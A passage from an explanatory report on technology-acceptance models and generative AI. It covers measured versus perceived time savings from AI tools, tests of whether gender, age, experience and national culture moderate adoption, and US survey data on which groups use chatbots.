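| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With a chatbot | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
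| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People judged their own speed well but misjudged the chatbot's. The measured saving of 7.5 seconds could be due to chance, and the easier tasks took 10 seconds longer with the chatbot. People may make this error partly because they mistake effort for time. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), an experiment with 1,237 people, tasks took equally long with and without AI but felt less effortful with it.

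Yu and colleagues also tested whether practice corrects the error. They randomly assigned people to do two tasks either with the chatbot or alone, then let everyone choose how to do two easy ones. People who had started with the chatbot chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also more inclined to think that it was faster, although on easy tasks it wasn't. Using the tool therefore strengthened the belief in its benefits while making that belief less accurate. The experiment covered only one session, so it can't show whether the error fades over months.

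### METR's later results

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that carry out programming tasks largely on their own. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for 47 new developers (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put people off. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore tended to exclude the developers who expected the most from AI and the tasks they expected it to help with most. Strong beliefs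 about a tool's usefulness are generally harder to test in this way, because fewer people who hold them will agree to work without the tool.

People can apparently be too optimistic about AI on average and still have some idea of where it helps most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

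Self-reported benefits have grown quickly. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. METR leans towards thinking that they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured benefits and adjusted for it. If so, telling people about the error may correct it better than practice does. But the staff may also have overcorrected, or their work may have differed from that of other respondents.

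### Timing office and design work

The UK's Department for Business and Trade checked the same kind of belief among office workers. It gave out 1,000 Copilot licences for October to December 2024, mostly to volunteers. Staff kept diaries of the time they saved. Because self-reports can be biased, the evaluators also observed people doing specific tasks.

Satisfaction was high, but the measured benefits were modest. Civil Service World's *Copilot* reports small time savings for most uses, the largest of them in writing. Scheduling and generating images took longer with Copilot than without it, usually because the output was poor or staff would not otherwise have taken on the task. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* adds that people made slides more than seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. The department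 found no evidence that Copilot had made it more productive. This does not show that Copilot had no effect, since small savings spread over many tasks are hard to detect in a department's output.

The measured time savings were clearer with a newer tool and a narrower task. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) tested Figma Make, which turns written requests into working designs. They all work for Figma, which sells the tool, but an outside firm recruited and timed the participants. Fifty designers and fifty product managers edited a social media app, half of them with the tool. Among those who finished, people with the tool took about 20% less time and rated the tasks as 16% easier.

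Most of that gain came from the product managers. The designers did not save a statistically significant amount of time overall, although they did save time on the most complex task. Yet 68% of professional designers in a 2026 survey used Figma's AI features. They may use them for other work or value them for something other than speed.

### Forecasting use without showing benefit

After METR's first trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. TAM would have predicted this because they believed that AI saved them time, and in the model that belief leads to use whether or not it is true. A high usefulness rating can therefore be good evidence that people will use a tool without being good evidence that they should.

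Becker and colleagues doubt that the mistaken belief fully explains why the developers kept using Cursor. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and a person might reasonably accept a slower tool that makes the day easier. One of Davis's six usefulness questions is about whether the system makes the job easier, but most of the others are about speed and performance, so the average of all six doesn't show which benefit a respondent has in mind. An employer paying for faster work would still want to know whether the tool makes the work faster or only easier. The housing department could ask its staff how useful the chatbot is to estimate how many licences they will use, but it would have to time the reports and count the errors to find out whether the licences are worth buying.

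People who underrate an AI tool may stay wrong longer than people who overrate it. Someone who overrates a chatbot keeps using it and can notice its faults. Someone who tried one in 2023, found it useless and stopped has no further experience that could change her mind, even though the models have improved a lot since then.

That rapid improvement also affects how researchers should read usefulness ratings. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) followed Chinese painters and asked them each year to rate AI's ability to reproduce an artistic style. The average rose from 0.33 in 2022 to 2.73 in 2023 and 6.43 in 2024. The painters had become more familiar with the tools, but the tools had also changed a great deal. A meta-analysis that pools several years of surveys on the usefulness of "ChatGPT" combines opinions about quite different models that share a name. Researchers could at least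 record which version each respondent had used, and when.

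## Whether gender, age, experience and culture change the model's links

A survey that reports one path coefficient from usefulness to intention treats the link as equally strong for a man of 22 who uses ChatGPT every day and a woman of 58 who first opened it last week. Davis's original model also treats the link as the same for everyone. In the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), the strength of the links can vary with gender, age, experience and voluntariness.

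### A weaker link or a lower level

A moderator is a variable that changes the strength of the link between two others. To test whether gender moderates the link from usefulness to intention, researchers add a product to the regression:

Intention = b₀ + b₁ × Usefulness + b₂ × Woman + b₃ × (Usefulness × Woman) + error

The variable Woman is 1 for women and 0 for men, so the link's strength is b₁ for men and b₁ + b₃ for women. Only b₃, the difference between the two, measures moderation by gender.

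| | Men's intention | Women's intention | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level difference only | 1 + 0.6 × Usefulness | 0.5 + 0.6 × Usefulness | −0.5 | 0 |
| Weaker link | 1 + 0.6 × Usefulness | 1 + 0.4 × Usefulness | 0 | −0.2 |

In the first row, women's intention is half a point lower than men's at every usefulness rating, but making the tool seem one point more useful raises both by 0.6. In the second row, the same improvement raises men's intention by 0.6 and women's by only 0.4, so the gap grows from 0.4 points among people who rate usefulness at 2 to 1.2 points among those who rate it at 6.

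The zero for b₂ in the second row means that women and men would have the same intention if they rated usefulness at zero, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 7. If everyone gives a rating of 5, men's intention is 4 and women's is 3, so a weaker link can lower a group's average intention. The average can also be lower when the link is equally strong in both groups. If both follow 1 + 0.6 × Usefulness, but men rate the tool at 5 and women rate it at 4, women's intention is 0.6 lower without any moderation.

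### The studies behind the predictions

The best-known evidence on gender comes from *Why Don't Men Ever Stop to Ask for Directions?* (Venkatesh and Morris, 2000). Venkatesh and Morris followed 156 women and 186 men in five organizations introducing new data-retrieval software that staff could choose whether to use. Everyone answered the same questions after a day of training, and again one month and three months later.

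| Path coefficient | Women, after training | Men, after training | Women, three months | Men, three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness → intention | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Ease → intention | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Subjective norm → intention | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Ease → usefulness | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In Venkatesh and Morris's study, usefulness mattered about twice as much to men, while ease of use mattered only to women. Other people's opinions mattered to women at first but not after three months. Venkatesh and Morris had expected ease of use to increase perceived usefulness more among men, but found no difference.

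Their predictions came from psychological research in which men cared more about accomplishing tasks, while women reported more anxiety about computers and gave more weight to other people's views. Some of that research dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and they acknowledged that parts of it might be outdated.

After training, men's ratings of ease varied less than women's (a standard deviation of 0.6 against 0.8), which shrinks men's standardised coefficient relative to women's. This explains some of the early gender gap in the link between ease and intention, but not the gap three months later. Multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of intention and dividing by that of ease converts it back to rating points. After training, one extra point of ease then goes with 0.41 points of intention for women and 0.18 for men. After three months, the figures are 0.40 and 0.05.

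There is less evidence on age. In *Age Differences in Technology Adoption Decisions* (2000), Morris and Venkatesh followed 118 workers for five months, using the Theory of Planned Behavior instead of TAM. Younger workers' decisions depended more on attitude, and older workers' decisions more on subjective norm and a sense of control over the behaviour. The effect of subjective norm also faded over time in this study.

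Venkatesh and colleagues built these patterns into UTAUT in 2003:

| Link | UTAUT expects it to be stronger for |
|---|---|
| Performance expectancy → intention | Men, younger workers |
| Effort expectancy → intention | Women, older workers, people with little experience |
| Social influence → intention | Women, older workers, people with little experience, compulsory use |
| Facilitating conditions → use | Older workers with more experience |

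The conditions in each row also combine. The effect of social influence depends jointly on gender, age, experience and voluntariness, so a full test needs a term that multiplies five variables. Few later researchers attempted this, and most studies that apply UTAUT leave the moderators out.

### Almost 2,000 samples

The largest test of these predictions covers technology in general. Blut, Chong and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT)*, combined 1,935 samples with 737,112 users in 77 countries. Venkatesh, who led the work on UTAUT, was one of the researchers. The team checked whether the share of women and the average age in each sample correlated with the strength of each link. If usefulness matters more to men, for example, the usefulness link should be weaker in samples with more women, giving a negative correlation.

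| Link with intention | Share of women, predicted | Share of women, found | Average age, predicted | Average age, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Negative | 0.05 | Negative | 0.05 |
| Ease of use | Positive | 0.02 | Positive | 0.05 |
| Social influence | Positive | −0.01 | Positive | 0.00 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, even though the row for usefulness is based on 907 samples. Blut and colleagues ran 46 tests of gender and age across all the links they examined, and four were significant. Chance alone could produce that many. Their p-values match one-sided tests, but they counted effects in either direction, so about one test in ten would be significant even with no real effect.

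They did not test voluntariness, because most studies don't report it, and their published moderator results don't include experience. They also say the 2003 finding on ease of use applies to "more experienced users", which conflicts with UTAUT's reasoning that effort matters most while users are new to a system.

A comparison of whole studies is weak evidence about individuals. Suppose usefulness predicts intention with a coefficient of 0.7 among engineers and 0.3 among nurses, because a chatbot does more of an engineer's work. Suppose also that women and men within each profession are alike. The engineering samples will be mostly male and the nursing samples mostly female, so a meta-analysis comparing these studies will find a strong "gender" effect that doesn't exist in any of them. Differences between professions can also hide a real gender effect.

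Even so, the null result counts against a gap as large as the one from 2000. If the link were 0.31 weaker for women everywhere, and the share of women had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across samples, the expected correlation would be:

−0.31 × 0.15 / 0.20 ≈ −0.23

Here 0.20 is the standard deviation of the link between samples. Blut and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.07. They probably filled in averages for samples that didn't report gender, which would pull the correlation towards zero but is very unlikely to have moved it from −0.23 to 0.05. Usefulness may well have mattered twice as much to men as to women in those five organizations, but this is unlikely to be true in general. A small difference could still have gone undetected.

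Blut and colleagues recommend that every UTAUT study include age and gender as moderators, although their own results give little reason to expect that doing so will improve predictions. The recommendation is sensible if the aim is to collect evidence from within studies, where women and men answer about the same tool.

The type of technology and whether respondents were students made more difference than gender or age. The correlation between social influence and intention was 0.52 for mobile technologies and 0.39 for others. It was 0.47 among students and 0.41 among everyone else, which is relevant to AI because many ChatGPT surveys use students.

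### Gender and experience in data on AI

The only pooled result on gender for AI tools comes from Santini and colleagues, who found that the link from attitude to intention was weaker in ChatGPT studies with more women (−0.26, 95% interval −0.50 to −0.02). If this figure compares an all-female sample with an all-male one, raising the share of women from 40% to 60% would weaken the link by about 0.05.

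The direction of this effect matches an older finding. In *A Longitudinal Field Investigation of Gender Differences in Individual Technology Adoption*, Venkatesh, Morris and Ackerman (2000) followed 355 workers who were learning a new system and found that attitude influenced men's decisions more than women's. But Santini and colleagues had only ten results for this link, so one or two unusual studies could have produced the effect. The problem of the nurses and engineers also applies here.

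Santini and colleagues had 29 results for the link from usefulness to intention, and they describe no gender effect on it. Yet their summary of findings presents the attitude result, which doesn't concern usefulness, as a sign that usefulness affects men's intentions more than women's.

The Danish survey by Humlum and Vestergaard allows a comparison between individuals. Planned use was higher for tasks with large expected time savings among both men (28% against 6%) and women (17% against 3%). Whether the link is weaker for women depends on how one measures it:

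| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in planned use | 22 percentage points | 14 percentage points |
| Odds with large savings, divided by odds without | 6.1 | 6.6 |

A regression on the percentages would find that expected savings matter less to women. A logistic regression, the more usual choice for yes-or-no answers, would find almost no difference. It works with odds (the share of tasks with a plan to use ChatGPT divided by the share without one). Both results are valid, because women planned to use ChatGPT less whatever they expected from it, and when two groups start from different levels, their links can be equal on one scale and unequal on another. Rating scales have a similar problem, because someone whose intention is already 7 out of 7 can't go higher.

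In the same survey's experiment, the experts' assessments raised only women's intentions, which is some evidence against the prediction made in 2000. If usefulness mattered twice as much to men, the assessments would more likely have raised only men's intentions, although men's beliefs also had less room to rise.

Experience made a clearer difference in the Danish data, where expected savings predicted intention better among workers who had already used ChatGPT (a correlation of about 0.35, against 0.11 for the rest). UTAUT doesn't predict this, because in that model experience changes the effects of effort, social influence and facilitating conditions, but not the effect of performance expectancy. The gap may again reflect different levels of intention, since hardly anyone who had never used ChatGPT planned to start. It is also unclear whether trying the tool makes people act on their beliefs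 or whether the people who tried it were the ones free to act on them.

Blut and colleagues offer indirect evidence on experience. The links from usefulness, ease of use and social influence to intention were all slightly stronger in more recent studies, with correlations of 0.07, 0.09 and 0.18 between the year and the strength of the link. They suggest that people who are used to technology in general can judge a new tool more easily. However, the technologies and many other things also changed over those years.

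### National culture

Researchers usually study culture with the scores that the psychologist Geert Hofstede assigned to countries. Power distance is how far people accept inequalities of power, achievement orientation (formerly "masculinity") is the value they place on competition and success, and indulgence is the value they place on enjoyment. Santini and colleagues found that these scores were related to the strength of two links:

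| Higher national score on | Usefulness → intention | Credibility → intention |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | −0.51 (−0.98 to −0.04) | −0.68 (−0.89 to −0.48) |
| Achievement orientation | 0.59 (0.02 to 1.16) | 0.31 (0.11 to 0.51) |
| Indulgence | 0.53 (0.14 to 0.93) | – |

Each coefficient can be plausibly explained. For example, people in a country that values success may act more readily on the belief that a tool improves their performance. But the intervals for usefulness are very wide, and two of them almost reach zero. The meta-analysis covers only 16 countries, and the credibility column is based on 12 results. Six links and eight possible moderators also allowed up to 48 tests, though Santini and colleagues had too little data for many of them. A few significant results would turn up among that many tests even if culture made no difference.

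The pattern doesn't appear in Blut and colleagues' much larger data set. Across 907 samples, the strength of the link from usefulness to intention correlated at −0.05 with power distance and −0.01 with achievement orientation. The sizes of these figures can't be compared with Santini and colleagues' coefficients, which are on a different scale, but a strong effect of achievement orientation should have been visible. ChatGPT could be an exception, though the theory doesn't explain why it would be.

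Overall, culture explained differences in the model's links somewhat better than age and gender did. Of Blut and colleagues' 92 tests of culture, 27 were significant, when chance would produce about nine. For instance, social influence had a slightly stronger link with intention in collectivist countries, where people put the group's needs before their own. The strength of that link had a correlation of −0.12 with individualism, which accounts for between 1% and 2% of its variation between samples.

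Santini and colleagues found that usefulness ratings of ChatGPT predict intention to use it better in countries that score high on indulgence. They mistake this stronger link for higher ratings, concluding that people in indulgent cultures tend to see ChatGPT as more useful and are therefore more likely to adopt it. The ratings themselves could be just as high, or higher, in countries that score low on indulgence.

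Their abstract lists national innovation as another significant moderator, but the rest of the paper doesn't support this. The results section describes no such effect, and the summary of findings covers only gender and culture. According to the limitations section, the innovation index and the Human Development Index had too few observations for a reliable analysis.

### China, where ChatGPT is blocked

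*Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* compares path coefficients from Chinese samples with those from everywhere else:

| Link with intention | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Ease of use | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Social influence | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The difference of 0.10 for usefulness could easily be due to chance. The pooled coefficient for all countries has a standard error of about 0.04. If the same studies were split into two equal groups, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 0.08, not much less than the observed difference, and an unequal split would make it larger. The difference for ease of use is twice as large and harder to attribute to chance.

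Collectivism could explain only part of the pattern. It fits Blut and colleagues' results for social influence and, more weakly, for usefulness, but not for ease of use. They expected ease of use to matter more in collectivist countries, but how much it mattered had almost no relation to individualism (−0.04).

Access to the tools is another possible explanation. For *Between Regulation and Accessibility*, Xie, Li and Cheng (2025) interviewed 15 students at a leading Chinese university in the summer of 2024. ChatGPT is blocked in China, so students bought VPNs (services that bypass the block), paid middlemen or borrowed accounts. One shared an account with her boyfriend, who was studying abroad, and lost access when they broke up. All 15 had also used Chinese chatbots, which were easy to reach and often built into apps they already had.

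These conditions could produce the coefficients without any difference in values. A student who needs a friend's account depends on other people for access, which would strengthen the link from social influence. A student who finds ChatGPT useful may not plan to use it if she can't access it. And if nearly everyone finds the Chinese chatbots easy to use, ratings of ease will vary too little to predict much. The interviews can't show how common these situations are, and they don't test moderation, but they do show that "China" covers much besides culture, including access to the tools.

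Blut and colleagues also note that two countries can differ in many ways besides the one being studied, so they recommend including many countries with different cultural profiles. Even then, a national score is an average, and Santini and colleagues acknowledge that it may not describe the people who answered a survey. Srite and Karahanna (2006) instead treat culture as a set of values that each person holds more or less strongly. If researchers measured those values in the questionnaire, they could compare a collectivist and an individualist student at the same Chinese university, who face the same blocked websites.

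### Why one survey rarely settles it

An ordinary survey is too small to detect realistic moderation. Suppose N people, half of them women, answer questions about usefulness and intention, and predictions of intention are off by about 0.8 standard deviations. The standard errors are then roughly:

Average link: 0.8 / √N

Difference between women's link and men's: 2 × 0.8 / √N

With 300 respondents, the standard error is 0.05 for the average link and 0.09 for the difference between women and men. A survey of that size would almost certainly be large enough to detect an average link of 0.4. If the link were 0.1 weaker for women, however, the survey would detect the difference only about one time in five. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 2,000 people.

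A null result from 300 people is therefore weak evidence that the groups are the same. A positive result is also suspect, because a difference has to reach about 0.18 to be significant in a sample that size. If the true difference is 0.1, every survey that finds a significant one will overstate it by 80% or more. The gap of 0.31 that Venkatesh and Morris found was large enough to be significant with 342 workers, but it could also be an overestimate.

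Some researchers fit the model separately to men and women, find a significant link only among men, and conclude that gender moderates it without testing whether the two links differ. Suppose the link is 0.30 for men and 0.20 for women, each with a standard error of 0.12. Only the men's link is significant, but the difference between the two is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.17, so these results don't show that gender changes the link.

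Pooling the raw answers from many surveys would help more than pooling their published results. Thirty surveys of 300 people would give 9,000 respondents, enough to detect a difference of about 0.05. Researchers could also compare women with men inside each survey, so differences between nursing and engineering samples would no longer affect the comparison.

### Whether the questions mean the same thing to everyone

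A larger sample doesn't help if the groups understand the questions differently. Researchers call a scale invariant when it measures the same belief in the same way in each group. The usual model of an answer is:

Answer = starting point + loading × belief + error

Researchers can compare the model's links across groups if the loadings are equal. To compare averages, they also need equal intercepts, because one group might give higher ratings than another while holding the same belief. They test the loadings by fitting the model once with separate loadings for each group and once with equal loadings, then checking whether the second version fits noticeably worse. They then test the intercepts the same way.

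A scale that is less reliable in one group than in another can produce a difference that looks like moderation. Suppose the true correlation between usefulness and intention is 0.70 for both young and old respondents, and the survey measures intention perfectly. If the usefulness scale has a reliability of 0.90 among the young and 0.60 among the old, the observed correlations will be 0.66 and 0.54. A researcher might conclude that usefulness matters less to older people, even though the gap arose only because older respondents found the questions more confusing.

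Blut and colleagues corrected their correlations for reliability, which deals with this kind of noise. The correction doesn't help when a question means different things to different groups. If people who are new to chatbots take "ease of use" to mean typing, and experienced users take it to mean checking the output, then the two links being compared involve different beliefs. Translation adds to this risk in comparisons between countries. Venkatesh and Morris tested their scales carefully, 15 times in all, but the tests they describe compared organizations and points in time, not women and men.

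### What gender may stand for

Even if a gender difference were well established, its cause would still be uncertain. Venkatesh and Morris expected ease of use to matter more to women partly because women reported more anxiety about computers and less confidence with them. If that is right, confidence is the real moderator, and gender predicts the strength of the link only as long as women are less confident on average. Santini and colleagues similarly treat gender as a stand-in for sensitivity to risk, concern with performance and confidence with technology. They advise companies to consider those traits, along with people's experience and tasks, instead of designing by gender.

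A job can have the same effect. Suppose most of the men in the housing department write reports, while most of the women interview tenants. The report writers can open the chatbot whenever they think it would help, but the interviewers can't easily type while a tenant is talking. Usefulness will then predict intention better among the men. Two of the Chinese students who had never used ChatGPT were women studying philosophy and clinical medicine, and neither had a VPN or an overseas account. Two who had legal access were men studying computer science, who got it through internships in the AI industry and exchange studies in the United States. With 15 interviews this proves nothing about gender, but it shows how field of study and access can differ along with gender.

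Venkatesh and Morris checked whether income, occupation, education or earlier computer experience explained the gender differences they found, and none did. This makes their finding more credible, though a sample of 342 gives such checks little power.

Venkatesh and Morris's data also suggest an explanation that they did not test. After three months, women rated the system's ease of use at 3.7 on average and men at 5.7. Suppose each extra point of ease raises everyone's intention by 0.4 up to a rating of 5, and adds nothing after that because the system is then easy enough. If most women rated the system below 5 and most men above it, separate regressions would find a strong link for women and almost none for men, even though a man and a woman with the same rating would respond to an improvement in the same way. Venkatesh and Morris come close to this explanation when they suggest that ease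 mattered less to men because they found the system easy.

Researchers can test such explanations by measuring the traits involved. The University of Arkansas' *Masculinity, Femininity, Androgyneity Influence Decisions on Adoption and Usage of New Technology* describes a study in which Venkatesh and Tracy Ann Sykes looked at psychological gender roles, which vary among both women and men. In a chatbot survey, researchers could more simply ask about confidence and add the product of ease and confidence to the regression, alongside the product of ease and gender. If the coefficient on the gender term then falls to about zero, the housing department should offer its help to staff who lack confidence, whether women or men.

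## Which groups use AI tools, and whether the model explains the gaps

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% of US adults under 30 use AI chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. The Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) could explain this gap if older people find chatbots less useful or harder to use. The gap could also have causes that the model leaves out, for example if fewer older people have heard of chatbots.

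### What each survey asked

Estimates of how many people use AI depend heavily on the question. Gottfried and colleagues at the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults whether they ever use chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Census Bureau asked whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months, and USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) breaks down the answers. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, used a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 adults, including 20,275 workers. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 every quarter. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reports figures from a study of employees by the pollster Gallup and two partners.

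| Source | Date | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, from USAFacts | June 2025 | Has anyone in the household used AI in the past two months? | 57% of adults |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | Do you ever use AI chatbots? | 49% of adults |
| Bick and colleagues | May 2026 | Do you use generative AI, at work or elsewhere? | 62% of adults under 65 |
| Bick and colleagues | May 2026 | Do you use it for your job? | 45% of workers |
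| Lazer and colleagues | June to August 2026 | Do you use AI for work at least monthly? | 45% of workers |
| Gallup, from Chalfant | Published October 2026 | Do you use AI at work at least weekly? | 28% of employees |

Pew recruits its panel from randomly chosen addresses. The Northeastern survey and Bick and colleagues' survey use online panels, so they may include too many people who are comfortable with computers, even though both use quotas and weights to match the population.

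The surveys agree better about who uses AI more:

| | Ever uses a chatbot (Pew) | Household uses AI (Census) | AI saves the worker an hour or more a week (Northeastern) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 62% | 38% |
| Women | 47% | 52% | 27% |
| Lowest income group | 41% | 40% | 19% |
| Highest income group | 66% | 77% | 54% |
| High school graduates | – | 46% | 20% |
| Highest education group | – | 75% | 59% |

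The surveys use different income and education brackets, and the last column shows reported benefit, not just use. The Census figures are the hardest to interpret because they cover household use, so a couple living together should give the same answer. The 10-point gap between men and women must therefore come from people who don't live with someone of the opposite sex, or from partners who differ in what they know about AI use at home. Adults aged 40 to 54 also reported more household use than those aged 25 to 39, perhaps because some have teenagers who use AI for homework.

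### What could produce a gap

Suppose that use in each group equals a starting level, a, plus a link, b, multiplied by the group's average usefulness rating, U. The gap between groups 1 and 2 is then:

Gap = b₂ × (U₁ − U₂) + (b₁ − b₂) × U₁ + (a₁ − a₂)

The formula, which economists call an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, splits the gap into parts due to differences in beliefs, differences in how strongly beliefs are linked to use, and everything else. For example, if group 1's weekly hours of use are 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 and group 2's are 0.5 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.1, the gap is 1.4 hours. Different beliefs account for 0.4 hours, the weaker link in group 2 for 0.5, and other differences, such as a blocked website, for 0.5.

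The split between the link and "everything else" depends on how researchers number the scale. If the usefulness ratings ran from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the same data would give 0.4 hours for the link and 0.6 for everything else, while the part due to beliefs would stay at 0.4.

Researchers can do this calculation only if they have measured beliefs and use for individuals in both groups, including people who don't use the tool. None of the large American surveys was designed to test TAM, so they provide some evidence about these three parts but no estimates of them.

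### Women and men

In 2024, 39% of American men and 28% of women said they had used a chatbot. By February 2026 the figures were 50% and 47%, according to Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026). Pew changed the wording of the question between the two surveys, but that seems unlikely to explain why the share rose so much more among women than among men. The remaining three-point gap is about as large as the sampling error.

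Men are also more likely than women to use a chatbot daily (27% against 20%). The same share of men and women use ChatGPT (44%), but men are more likely to use Gemini (29% against 20%) and Copilot (22% against 13%). Among employed people, men are somewhat more likely to use chatbots at work (40% against 35%).

Different beliefs could explain some of the gap in use between men and women. In the Pew survey, 35% of men and 25% of women said chatbots help their productivity. Dividing by the share who use chatbots gives about 70% of male users and 53% of female users. This looks different from Denmark, where women were less likely to use ChatGPT although they expected it to save time on as many tasks as men did. But the Danish study compared men and women in the same occupations and asked what ChatGPT could do, while Pew asked about benefits people had already noticed. Someone who uses a chatbot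 every day at work has more chances to notice benefits, so the gap in beliefs may be a result of the gap in use.

Ease of use could also help explain the gender gap. About 44% of male users and 32% of female users are extremely or very confident with chatbots. That fits TAM, though confidence may come from practice.

Access at work can't fully explain the Copilot gap. Many people get Copilot through their employer's office software, but Gemini has the same nine-point gap even though anyone can open it for free, as they can ChatGPT.

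### Education, income and occupation

The education gap is much larger. Lazer and colleagues found that 74% of workers with a graduate degree use AI for work at least monthly, compared with 30% of high school graduates. Among users, about 80% of those with a graduate degree and 67% of high school graduates say it saves them an hour or more a week. If high school graduates used AI at the same rate as workers with a graduate degree, and two thirds of users still saved that much time, the share of all high school graduates who do so would rise from 20% to 49%. That would close 29 of the 39 points between the groups, so most of the gap in time saved reflects who uses AI at all.

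Among workers who use AI monthly, 51% say it is making people in their line of work more productive, compared with 10% of other workers. TAM predicts a difference like this, but using AI can also produce the belief that it is useful, and the type of job can produce both the use and the belief. In information and technology, 74% of workers say AI saves them at least an hour a week, compared with 20% in hospitality. A hotel cleaner who doubts that AI helps cleaners is probably right, and TAM would correctly predict that she doesn't use it. But she doesn't use it because of the nature of her work, and her rating of AI's usefulness only reflects that.

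In some occupations, AI use is far lower than expected from the tasks involved. Bick and colleagues compared actual use with predictions from an "exposure score", which measures how many of an occupation's tasks AI could speed up.

| Occupation | Predicted use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
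| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |

Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules, fixed procedures and weaker computer skills limit clerical workers' use of AI, while people with more freedom in their jobs find uses that the scores missed. Privacy rules and fixed procedures fall outside TAM. A medical secretary, for example, could find a chatbot useful and easy to use but not be allowed to paste patients' records into it. The figures for individual occupations are rough because an occupation needed only 20 respondents to be included, and some of the largest prediction errors are probably due to chance.

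### Young adults who use AI and expect harm from it

In versions of TAM that include attitude, a favourable attitude leads people to use a tool. Pew's results by income seem to fit this, but its results by age don't.

| Group | Uses chatbots | Expects AI to affect them positively | Expects AI to affect them negatively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower income | 41% | 17% | 32% |
| Middle income | 49% | 22% | 32% |
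| Upper income | 66% | 34% | 24% |
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 20% | 37% |
| Ages 30–49 | 61% | 26% | 30% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% | 24% | 28% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 17% | 28% |

Adults under 30 are as likely as upper-income adults to use chatbots, but they expect more harm than good from AI, while upper-income adults expect more good than harm. Young adults are also the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, with 48% expecting a negative impact over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over.

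This is not strong evidence against the link from attitude to use, because Pew did not measure attitude as TAM defines it, a person's evaluation of using the tool. Someone can think that AI will ruin the job market and still be glad to have a chatbot explain their homework. Fishbein and Ajzen warned about this kind of mismatch.

Some of Pew's questions relate more directly to the tool itself. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports that views on productivity differ little by age. On creativity, the published percentages imply that 30% of users under 30 think chatbots hurt theirs, compared with 9% of users aged 65 and over. So young users seem less favourable even when the question is about their own use. But only 23% of people aged 65 and over use chatbots, and they are probably the keenest of their age group, while the 66% of adults under 30 who use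 them probably include many reluctant users.

More favourable attitudes therefore don't appear to explain why young adults use chatbots more. Three other explanations have some support:

- **Ease of use.** About 47% of users under 30 are extremely or very confident with chatbots, compared with 26% of users aged 65 and over.
- **Awareness.** Among people aged 65 and over, 30% have heard nothing at all about chatbots, so they have no belief for TAM to work with. If none of them use one, about 33% of the older people who have heard of chatbots do. Raising the whole group to that level would close 10 of the 43 points between the oldest and youngest adults.
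- **Interest.** Six in ten non-users of all ages called lack of interest a major reason for not using chatbots, while fewer than a third said the same of not knowing how. Lack of interest could mean that they see no use for a chatbot. But Pew asked about only five possible reasons, and neither cost nor an employer's rules was among them.

Reluctant users also fit the 1989 version of TAM better than the 1985 version, because the 1989 version links usefulness directly to intention, while in the 1985 version usefulness affects use only through attitude.

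At work, young people's views of AI match their experience better. Lazer and colleagues found that 27% of workers aged 18 to 24 expect AI to have only a negative effect on their job in the next five years, compared with about 15% of those aged 25 to 64. The youngest workers were also less likely than those aged 25 to 44 to say that AI saves them time (25% against 39%). They may have junior jobs in which AI is less helpful and more of a threat.

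### What group averages can hide

None of these averages show whether a particular young adult who worries about AI uses it more or less than one who doesn't. Suppose that, within each age group, people who don't expect AI to harm them are 20 percentage points more likely to use a chatbot. Combined with Pew's shares, this gives:

| | Doesn't expect harm | Expects harm | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
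| Ages 18–29 | 73% use a chatbot | 53% | 66% |
| Ages 65 and over | 29% use a chatbot | 9% | 23% |

In this example, the more worried group uses chatbots nearly three times as much as the other group, but within each group, people who worry more tend to use them less. Concluding from the group totals that worry makes people use AI would be an ecological fallacy, which means mistaking a pattern between groups for a pattern between individuals.

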